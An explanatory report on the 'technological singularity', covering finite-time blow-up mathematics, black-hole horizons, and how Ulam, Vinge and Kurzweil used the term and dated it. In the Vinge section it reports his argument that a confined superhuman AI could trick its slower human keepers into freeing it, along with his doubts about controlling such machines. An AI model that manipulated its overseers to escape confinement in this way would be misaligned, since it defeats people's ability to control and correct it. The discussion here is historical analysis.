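# The technological singularity as event horizon and as open frontier: how Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil used the term

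## What "singularity" and "event horizon" mean in mathematics, physics and history

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by technology, usually through the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. Some people who expect it compare it to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that nobody outside can see past. Others describe it as the start of an endless expansion of intelligence. This report calls that second view the "open frontier", though no school of thought goes by that name. The two views seem to conflict, because anyone who can describe the expansion has apparently seen past the boundary. Whether they do conflict depends on what people meant by "singularity", and three writers did most to shape its meaning. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction.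 Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and its dangers, and founded the online forum LessWrong. The usage never settled, and LessWrong's glossary gives the term "a number of different meanings", from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

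In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or equation stops giving a sensible value. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it is undefined, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero from above. A forecast can also contain a singularity if the law of growth behind it is steep enough. Fast growth alone does not guarantee one, which popular discussions of the singularity often get wrong.

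If a quantity x, such as the world's total computing power, grows in proportion to its size, then dx/dt = kx, where k is a constant. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting size. Under this exponential growth, x becomes enormous but is still finite at every date.

Now suppose that x grows at a rate proportional to its square, dx/dt = kx². Each doubling of x makes it grow four times as fast. The reciprocal 1/x falls at the constant rate k until it reaches zero. The quantity itself follows x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is its starting value, and goes to infinity at time T = 1/(kx₀). Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or a blow-up. With x₀ = 1, k = 0.1 and time in years, the blow-up comes after 10 years.

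| Year | dx/dt = 0.1x | dx/dt = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |
| 100 | 22,026 | no value |

The exponential curve doubles every 6.9 years. The other curve takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 the second, 1.25 the third, and so on. These times add up to 10 years, so the curve goes through infinitely many doublings and grows without limit as it approaches year 10.

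Early data barely distinguish the two laws. After one year the curves stand at 1.105 and 1.111, a gap too small to detect in any real measurement of technology. Any law of the form dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero, also blows up at a finite date, but a smaller ε can put that date much later. With the same k and x₀, an ε of 0.1 gives year 100 and an ε of 0.01 gives year 1,000. A forecaster who fits such a curve to past growth to predict a date therefore depends on the value of ε, which the data may not determine precisely.

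No point on an exponential curve stands out as the date of a singularity. The stretch from year 100 to year 110 has exactly the same shape as the stretch from year 0 to year 10, once the vertical scale is adjusted. Anyone who dates a singularity on an exponential curve has to get the date from something else, such as the year in which they expect machines to pass some threshold.

Equations that describe something real can also blow up, and fluids give a recent example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and air flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an AI system, that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Two months later, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized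 Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported a further proof for fluid with no outside force acting on it. In that proof, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, built a flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales and in ever shorter times, similar to the shrinking doubling times.

Water consists of molecules, so equations that treat it as a continuous substance stop describing it before any speed becomes infinite. A blow-up in those equations marks the point where a different theory is needed. A finite-time singularity in a model of technological growth should be read the same way. Some part of the model will fail before the predicted date, but the curve doesn't show which part.

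### The singularity and the horizon of a black hole

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025). By the usual test, a spacetime is singular if a traveller's path ends after a finite time by her own watch and no larger spacetime exists in which it could continue. Many physicists conclude that general relativity fails at singularities, as older theories fail where their formulas return infinity. Others hope that singularities are a real phenomenon unlike any yet known.

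The event horizon is the surface that surrounds the singularity, and nothing inside it can escape. For a black hole without spin or charge, its distance from the centre depends only on mass: about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun and a little under a centimetre for the mass of the Earth. There is no physical barrier at the horizon, and the matter inside need not be dense when the black hole forms. A ball of ordinary water with a couple of hundred million times the mass of the Sun would already lie inside its own horizon.

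A traveller who crosses the event horizon of a black hole of four million solar masses has up to about a minute before she reaches the singularity. She cannot steer around it, because it lies ahead of her in time.

Discussions of the technological singularity often merge the singularity with the event horizon. The name comes from the singularity, where a theory breaks down, while the claim that nobody can see past it describes the horizon. A writer can hold one of these ideas without the other. If present-day models failed at some date and better ones replaced them, there would be a breakdown but no lasting limit on what people could predict.

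The term "event horizon" also predates its use for black holes. The physicist Wolfgang Rindler coined it in *Visual Horizons in World Models* (1956) for models of the whole universe, in some of which light from certain distant events never reaches a given observer, however long the observer waits. Rindler defined a horizon as "a frontier between things observable and things unobservable". He used "frontier" to mean a border, whereas in "open frontier" the word has its American sense of land open to whoever moves in.

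An event horizon has three properties that are easy to confuse: outsiders cannot see in, nobody who enters can come back, and a person notices nothing special while crossing it.

Suppose a woman falls towards a black hole and flashes a lamp at every tick of her watch. Observers at a safe distance receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, because light from nearer the horizon takes longer to escape. The flashes also arrive redder and fainter, and the observers never receive one from the moment she crosses the horizon. To them she seems to freeze just above it and fade from view, so they have to calculate when she crosses. She can still receive light from outside after crossing, because it falls in behind her.

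An event horizon prevents escape more strictly than strong gravity does under Newton's laws. In the eighteenth century, John Michell and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that a body could be heavy and compact enough to hold back its own light. Under Newton's laws, a rocket could still leave such a body by keeping its engines on. Under relativity, nothing can escape from inside the horizon, because nothing travels faster than light and even light directed outward ends at the singularity.

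The falling woman sees no sign of the horizon as she crosses it and feels no jolt, and her watch ticks as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she could not locate the horizon with any measurements made on the spot, however good her instruments, because its position depends on the whole future of the spacetime. Its current position depends partly on what will fall in later.

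This calm crossing requires a large black hole. Gravity pulls harder on the feet of someone falling feet first than on her head. At the horizon of a black hole of ten solar masses, the difference over two metres of height would be about twenty million times the Earth's gravity, and she would die well before reaching the horizon. The difference at the horizon is inversely proportional to the square of the black hole's mass, so at four million solar masses it is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, too little to feel. NASA (2024) simulated a camera falling through the horizon of a black hole of roughly that size, similar to the one at the centre of our galaxy.

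Outside observers can't see into a black hole, and nothing that enters can get back out, because nothing travels faster than light. In history, no common cause links unpredictability and irreversibility. Biologists can foresee the extinction of a species years ahead, even though nobody may be able to undo it. Being unable to see ahead also means something different in history. No signal reaches us from next Tuesday, yet people can predict a good deal about it by reasoning from what they already know. If the metaphor is meant literally, it must mean that this kind of reasoning stops working at some date. That limit could more plainly be called a prediction horizon.

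A prediction horizon might resemble the horizon at sea more than the edge of a black hole. For someone standing on a beach, the visible horizon is a little under five kilometres away. It depends on the observer's position, so someone who sails one kilometre towards it sees another kilometre of water, and someone who climbs a cliff sees much farther. By contrast, an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon, however close they get. Forecasters have always had a horizon that recedes as they approach it. People in 1900 could say little about 1950, and people in 1940 could say rather more. Calling the technological singularity an event horizon means claiming that this limit will stop receding, and that people who live a year before the event will know hardly more about what follows than people who live fifty years before it. That claim is much stronger than "the far future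 is hard to predict", and it needs its own argument.

### How the word came into history

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in human history is in Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), a tribute to a friend of 25 years. Von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue as before.

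Ulam's account of the remark is one sentence in a long article, and he gave no date for the conversation. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence but not in this one, so it is impossible to tell which of the two men came up with "singularity". Ulam wrote only that technology gives the "appearance" of approaching a point past which life as people know it could not go on. He did not claim that the future past that point is unknowable, and he did not mention computers or minds greater than human ones.

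The surrounding passage suggests a concern with human culture. Ulam had just reported von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". On that reading, human minds still exist after the singularity but are occupied with something else. But von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata and organisms and may well have talked about machines that evening, and Ulam's sentence is consistent with either reading.

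The image was almost certainly mathematical. When Ulam wrote, "black hole" was not yet a common name, and would not be until the late 1960s, while Rindler's event horizons were two years old and belonged to cosmology. "Essential singularity" was a standard mathematical term. Near an ordinary pole, such as that of 1/z, a function grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, such as that of e^(1/z), it comes arbitrarily close to every complex value in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, so it does not approach a single limit. Ulam may have had this in mind, or may have used "essential" in its everyday sense. A page later he described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they first know it. Analytic continuation cannot supply a value at an essential singularity,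 but Ulam did not connect the two remarks, and it would be rash to build a theory of forecasting on them. He recorded that von Neumann was mostly right about the Second World War but wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately after it.

The papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include a draft that Ulam sent on 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The draft already contains the singularity sentence as it was later printed, so the sentence was not a late addition by an editor. Ulam later revised the forecasting remark, which reads "analytic prolongation" in the draft. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

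Vinge did not claim to have coined the term, though popular accounts often credit him with it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quoted Ulam's sentence in full and attributed the word to von Neumann, with slightly more confidence than Ulam's wording allows. He thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". The statistician I. J. Good had already published the idea of machines that design better machines in 1965, under the name "intelligence explosion". Vinge's contribution was to apply the older word to the arrival of greater-than-human minds and define it as the point where "our models must be discarded".

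## Vinge: a limit on what humans can foresee

Vinge came to the idea of the singularity through a problem with writing fiction. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, in which scientists would first try the device on a chimpanzee. His younger sister told him that it sounded pretty dull apart from the chimpanzee, as he recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001). So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, published it in March 1966. Norman, the chimpanzee, can call up anything in the American government's files. The link raises his intelligence to about a human's, so a human author could work out what he would think.

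Vinge planned to follow it with "the important story, the one with a human hero". Campbell rejected the sequel, saying that nobody could write about a character with superhuman intelligence. *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), published on the site Classics of Science Fiction, calls this silly, since Campbell had published stories about spaceflight and atomic bombs long before anyone built either. But an author only has to say what an invented rocket does, whereas a superhuman character has to make plans, and any plan the author can think up is one a human can think up. The author can partly get around this by spending a month on a decision that the character makes in a second. That produces a very fast human, which Vinge later considered the less interesting kind of superhuman.

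### The centre of the black hole

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference, he recalled in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*. He told the audience that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman AI would be "fundamentally unintelligible". While speaking, he thought of a black hole, because outsiders can learn only a few things about one. In general relativity, these are its mass, electric charge and spin.

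Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. Later accounts often change its wording. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that history would reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was comparing it to the singularity, not the event horizon. A press summary on ArtsJournal, *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, says he compared it to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", though a black hole has no singularity at its edge. Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons.

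The physics partly supports his choice of the centre. Stephen Hawking wrote, in a passage reprinted by the Long Now Foundation, that the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down at the singularity. But the horizon hides the centre from outsiders, so readers told that something in a black hole is impenetrable will probably picture the horizon.

In his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge described a singularity in mathematics as a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics as a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He had said in a 1997 interview, which the philosopher Max More reprinted in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that the word was not meant to imply "that some variable blows up to infinity".

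Vinge was not always so moderate. On a page from Elon University, the writer Kevin Kelly quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This is a far stronger claim than the 2005 wording, which would also fit the invention of printing or agriculture. Whether complete unknowability follows from greater intelligence is a separate question.

### Marooned in Realtime

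Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is set after a singularity that none of its characters saw. They have travelled into the future in "bobbles", force fields that stop time inside them, and they gather on an empty Earth 50 million years from now. Everyone else vanished in the 23rd century, as Kirkus Reviews noted. The survivors consider alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war as explanations.

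One character reasons from the trends instead, in a speech quoted in the *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a scholarly book on science fiction. The character says that almost every measure of progress had been growing exponentially. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence, and by the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal they could state without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, "but not what we could understand". The character calls this a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down" and the old models must be replaced by new ones that are beyond our intelligence.

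The speaker lives after the event and still can't say what it was, so the obstacle in the novel must be the human mind, not distance in time.

Vinge was less cautious about the date in his afterword than in the story. According to Victoria Varga's review *Put government in a museum* (1987), he predicted a change that his readers might live through. He also wondered whether other species in the galaxy had already gone through it, which might explain why we hear nothing from them.

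### The argument of 1993

Vinge gave his fullest argument in an essay presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Its reasoning can be divided into five steps.

1. Technology can produce minds more intelligent than human ones. There are four routes: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.
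2. When such minds drive progress, progress will be much faster.
3. This progress will include making still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale.
4. Developments that people thought might take a million years will therefore probably happen within a century.
5. At that point human models of the world stop working, and people have to discard them.

The number of routes gave Vinge confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But all four depend on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would have hindered them all. Vinge said that the first three depend largely on it. In 2003 he annotated the essay for a reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013), and added that biology depends on it indirectly.

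Vinge based his case for faster progress on an analogy with evolution. Animals can solve problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a change by whether creatures live or die. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. The analogy shows that one such jump in speed has happened, and Vinge expected a similar one from machines that run these simulations much faster.

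He said of the third step only that there "seems no reason" why it should not happen, and cited I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The shrinking time scales resemble the shrinking doubling times of a finite-time singularity, but Vinge wrote no equation and described the process as an "exponential runaway".

The gap between the last two steps is the widest. If a thousand years of ordinary progress arrived in a decade, people would be overwhelmed, but a historian could still explain to them afterwards what had happened. Speed alone doesn't make old models useless, so Vinge's argument depends on minds of a different kind.

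### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". At a million times human speed, it would get through about 19,000 years of thought in one of our weeks. He used "strong superhumanity" for a better mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that meant. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever produce a human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living". At a million times normal speed those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would have more experience but still have a dog's mind.

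Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. His example of a dog's mind running at high speed shows convincingly that speed is no substitute for ability, though it can't show that anything is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs.

In a 1997 interview, Vinge explained the difference with his favourite example, Mark Twain. If a time machine brought Twain to that year, Vinge said, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Ten years later, Vinge said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

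Twain could not have predicted the world of 1997 either, so the comparison is about whether someone could understand the future once they saw it, not whether they could foresee it. Vinge claims that humans could neither foresee the singularity nor understand it once it came.

The limit therefore depends on the observer's intelligence. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge recalled a friend in robotics who accepted all of his claims except this one. The friend held that the future is "not unintelligible if you are riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who enhance their own minds would find the world after the singularity intelligible, but said it would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me".

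Yudkowsky later labeled Vinge's view "Event Horizon", but Vinge's limit is more like the horizon at sea, because it applies only to what people can foresee if they stay as they are.

### The opaque wall across the future

Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay consistent with known science, ran into this limit early. In 1993 Vinge wrote that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. Even an empire spanning the solar system seemed to belong to beings beyond human understanding. In *Omni* he had suggested that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

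In 2003 Vinge reported that his colleagues had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or keeping them away from the plot. His own best-known trick is in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Near the centre, in the Unthinking Depths, even human-level intelligence is impossible. Next comes the Slow Zone, where people can think but can't travel faster than light, and then the Beyond, where they can do both. Black Gate's *Vernor Vinge, October 2, 1944 — March 20, 2024* (2024) explains that the singularity belongs to the Transcend, outside the galaxy. Vinge called this scheme "a magical assumption". In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) he had software fail instead, which left the characters digging through code thousands of years old.

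Charles Stross tried to depict the change more directly in *Accelerando* (2005), which runs through it from the 2010s to the 2070s. Vinge thought it probably the most courageous attempt. According to Vinge, Stross said that by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming to depict such a world. Even in *Accelerando*, according to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters who watch the change from outside keep their essential humanity. In Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character promises that people will learn to control the singularity as they learned to control fire. Others were tired of the subject by then. A 1994 item in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* treated it as an illness whose sufferers dismiss genetic engineering as obsolete.

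The wall is weak evidence that a singularity is coming, because the writers who felt it already believed that superhuman minds were on the way. They also needed characters readers could follow, whatever the future turns out to be like.

### What Vinge predicted all the same

Vinge thought the world after the singularity was unknowable, but he made many forecasts, mostly about the years before it. In a talk, Vinge (2010) explained why. Asked whether anyone knew more than in 1993, he answered "no" about the world after the singularity and "maybe 'yes'" about the run-up to it.

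The 1993 essay opens with a forecast that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty years. To avoid being accused of moving the deadline, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

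He based the dates largely on hardware, and experts disagreed widely about how much of it a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop, a minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes 20 years and a factor of ten billion takes 66, so hardware would match the brain in about 2012 or about 2058. The later date falls after Vinge's window, and he conceded that there might never be a singularity if the larger estimate was right.

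He also listed signs to watch for. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until only a small elite had truly productive jobs, fulfilling the old predictions of "true technological unemployment". Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. This had once taken decades and now seemed to take eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

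Vinge was pessimistic about controlling superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them and examining their results before use. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them. This argument needs only weak superhumanity, so it holds even if minds of a higher kind are impossible. Vinge was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous models. He thought that, because of the same competition, a law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

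If nobody could prevent or confine the new minds, the human race might die out. Vinge thought there might be worse outcomes. People use animals in many ways, and superhuman minds might likewise use human-level ones, perhaps as components that only process signals or as workers whose devotion to one task we would consider insane.

### A golden age with no end of progress

The same essay contains one of the more extravagant descriptions of an open frontier. Vinge was answering Gunther Stent, a biologist who had argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would end in general comfort. Vinge thought this was roughly what would happen if the singularity never came. If it did come, and turned out as well as anyone could hope, humans would become their own successors, there could be "a golden age that also involved progress", and people could live as long as the universe lasted.

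They could not stay the same people, however. After a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To go on living, it has to grow, and once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with its original self. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge compared this to a person looking back at the fertilised egg he came from: "I'm sure that I understand my zygote as well as it ever understood itself".

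A mind with a limited number of possible states must eventually repeat itself, but this doesn't determine when. Vinge's estimate of a few thousand years was a guess, and in the interview he spoke of people living 10,000 to 100,000 years before the trouble becomes serious.

Strongly superhuman minds would also exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and they might copy or merge parts of themselves. Vinge thought the result "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of separate, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels. He still expected some ethics to apply, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He also thought much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

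Vinge said a good deal about a future he thought was hidden behind an opaque wall. He described general conditions that he thought any such future would have to meet, such as a lasting mind's need to grow, but he did not say what the minds would do.

### Takeoffs, and the future without one

In his 2003 annotations, Vinge asked how long the transition would take. In a "hard takeoff", superhuman minds gain control within a few hundred hours, while in a "soft takeoff" the change takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff. The worst hard takeoff he could imagine was an arms race in which two states surrendered all human judgment in the last few hours.

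He returned to the hard takeoff in a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo excerpted in *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*. In this scenario, an experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. To argue that this was plausible, he cited the Slammer worm, malicious software that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and the speed at which early humans changed the world compared with other animals. Slammer shows how fast software can spread, but that is only part of what a hard takeoff requires, and the worm's copies were no cleverer than the original.

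Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In 2003 he decided that the strongest objection was that people might build the hardware but never manage to write the software. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If that were true, software would improve only linearly, by the same amount every two years, while hardware doubled in that time.

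He based a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, on this idea. In what he called the Age of Failed Dreams, huge software projects collapse, demand for better chips disappears, and by 2040 old nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is. He sketched three futures that could follow: nuclear war, a long peace with a smaller population, and cycles of disaster and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the peace, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

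In his notes for that evening, Vinge called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future", which leaves open that a catastrophe was more likely. The organisers' summary, the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), omits "non-catastrophic", which makes him sound more confident than he was. He had grown somewhat calmer about extinction because he now thought that wise machines would keep humans as a backup that can function without massive connectivity. When his host asked how long the machines would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, Vinge answered, "About four hours."

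### The forecasts in late 2026

Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, at 79. In the *New York Times* obituary, *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79*, Richard Sandomir (2024) observed that Vinge's thirty-year prediction had not come true. Its deadline had passed a year earlier, but the 2005 to 2030 window, which Vinge reaffirmed in 2003 and 2010, has four years left.

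In 2007 and 2010 he defined the event as the creation of beings "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". By December 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, including the fluids problem described earlier, but none had met that definition. Still, his guess of 2030 looks far better now than when he made it.

Vinge was wrong about the easiest route to superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he thought it "very likely" that enhancing humans would be much easier than building superhuman machines from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. Computers have since advanced much further than brain implants or biological enhancement. His suggestion that teams of humans and computers work together on problems usually left to machines alone has held up better. Mathematicians now use AI in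 roughly this way.

Automation has reached high-level work, such as programming and mathematical research, much as Vinge expected. The mass unemployment that was supposed to come with it has not appeared in the United States. The Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived either, since software uses all the computing power that chipmakers can supply and demand keeps growing.

So far the change has taken years and happened largely in public, which fits a soft takeoff. That is only mild evidence against a hard takeoff, which Vinge defined in 2005 as coming "without obvious precursors", so the years before one could look much like recent years.

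## Kurzweil: exponential growth and the spread of intelligence

Kurzweil's singularity depends on the price of computing, whereas Vinge's depends on the arrival of a better kind of mind. Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for the blind and a synthesiser that imitated orchestral instruments, and he followed hardware trends mainly to avoid research that no existing or coming computer could support, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* (2024). He later turned those trends into a general theory of progress with dated predictions.

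### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology is a form of evolution, and that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips, so better chips can run better design software and the next generation comes sooner. If progress speeds up in proportion to what people have already achieved, it grows exponentially.

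Spending adds a second feedback loop, because as computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on improving it. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to over a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate itself increases, so doubling times get shorter.

No single method can sustain exponential growth. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one such curve, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. In his theory, a new method takes over whenever the old one reaches its limits. He counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would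 come sixth.

His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much calculation $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The curve was impressively smooth through four changes of technology. But four such changes in one industry are weak evidence for a law about all technology. Computing is also the industry anyone looking for such a law would pick, whereas airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

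Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in the year 2000. Steady doubling would give about 15,000, but he expected the doubling to speed up. Progress has no standard unit, so this claim is much harder to check than one about computer prices.

Kurzweil supported the theory with a small model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW, the equation for exponential growth. He then let spending on computers, N, rise exponentially with time, which gives dW/dt = bNV. If N = e^(rt), the solution is W = W₀ exp[(ab/r)(e^(rt) − 1)],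 where W₀ is the starting value of W. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially.

Kurzweil's published algebra contains a slip here. His final formula has the form (B^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to B^(cdt²) and makes the growth rate rise only linearly. He fitted a true double exponential to the historical data, so the slip doesn't affect his forecasts.

A double exponential is finite at every date. The model would reach infinity at a finite date if spending rose in proportion to knowledge (W) instead of with time, because dW/dt would then be proportional to W². Growth would no longer be exponential if each discovery made the next one slightly harder. With dW/dt proportional to W^0.9, knowledge would eventually grow only as the tenth power of time. Kurzweil called his assumptions conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects, but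 he didn't test the exponent of W.

His own later figures fall short of the forecast. The curve he fitted in 2001 implies that a dollar would buy about 200,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil put the actual gain at about 11,200 times after inflation, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. That is still extraordinary growth, but the doubling time had lengthened since 2001, and the theory required it to shorten. The New Republic was too generous in writing that many of his claims about computing power had "landed on dimes".

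### Human-level AI in 2029

To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2006 he was using 10^16, the top of a range that started at 10^14. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing to match a brain around 2023. On a curve that doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years.

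Kurzweil also allowed time to develop the software that machine intelligence would need in addition to powerful hardware. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he thought researchers would understand all of the brain's several hundred regions within two decades. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

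Neuroscientists have not explained the brain in that way. The language models that made Kurzweil's date credible came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Cheap computing made that training possible, so he was right that hardware was important, though mostly wrong about where the software would come from.

Other forecasts have moved closer to Kurzweil's. A 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at about 2060, Kurzweil noted, while the forecast on the site Metaculus had reached 2029 by May 2022 and was later as early as 2026. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as still expecting artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in 2029, and as doubting Elon Musk's date of 2026 because people "really won't be convinced" so soon.

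Kurzweil's target has since become harder. In 2024 he pointed out that a machine would have to hide many of its abilities to pass the Turing test, since no human answers every mathematical question instantly. He now defines AGI as expert ability across thousands of fields, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil*. AI is already producing new mathematics, so 2029 is a reasonable guess even for this stricter target.

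### The singularity in 2045

Kurzweil reserved the word "singularity" for an expansion of intelligence well beyond human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he dated it. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy at least 10^17 calculations per second. The world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would add at least 10^26 calculations per second, and 10^26 is the combined capacity of ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

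AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found no reason why the singularity should come at a billion times human capacity. If machines match all of humanity in the early 2030s, that might well be disruptive enough. AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil compared a year's production of computers with the existing population of brains, which is a minor flaw, and that he never measured whether software would arrive on time, which is a bigger one.

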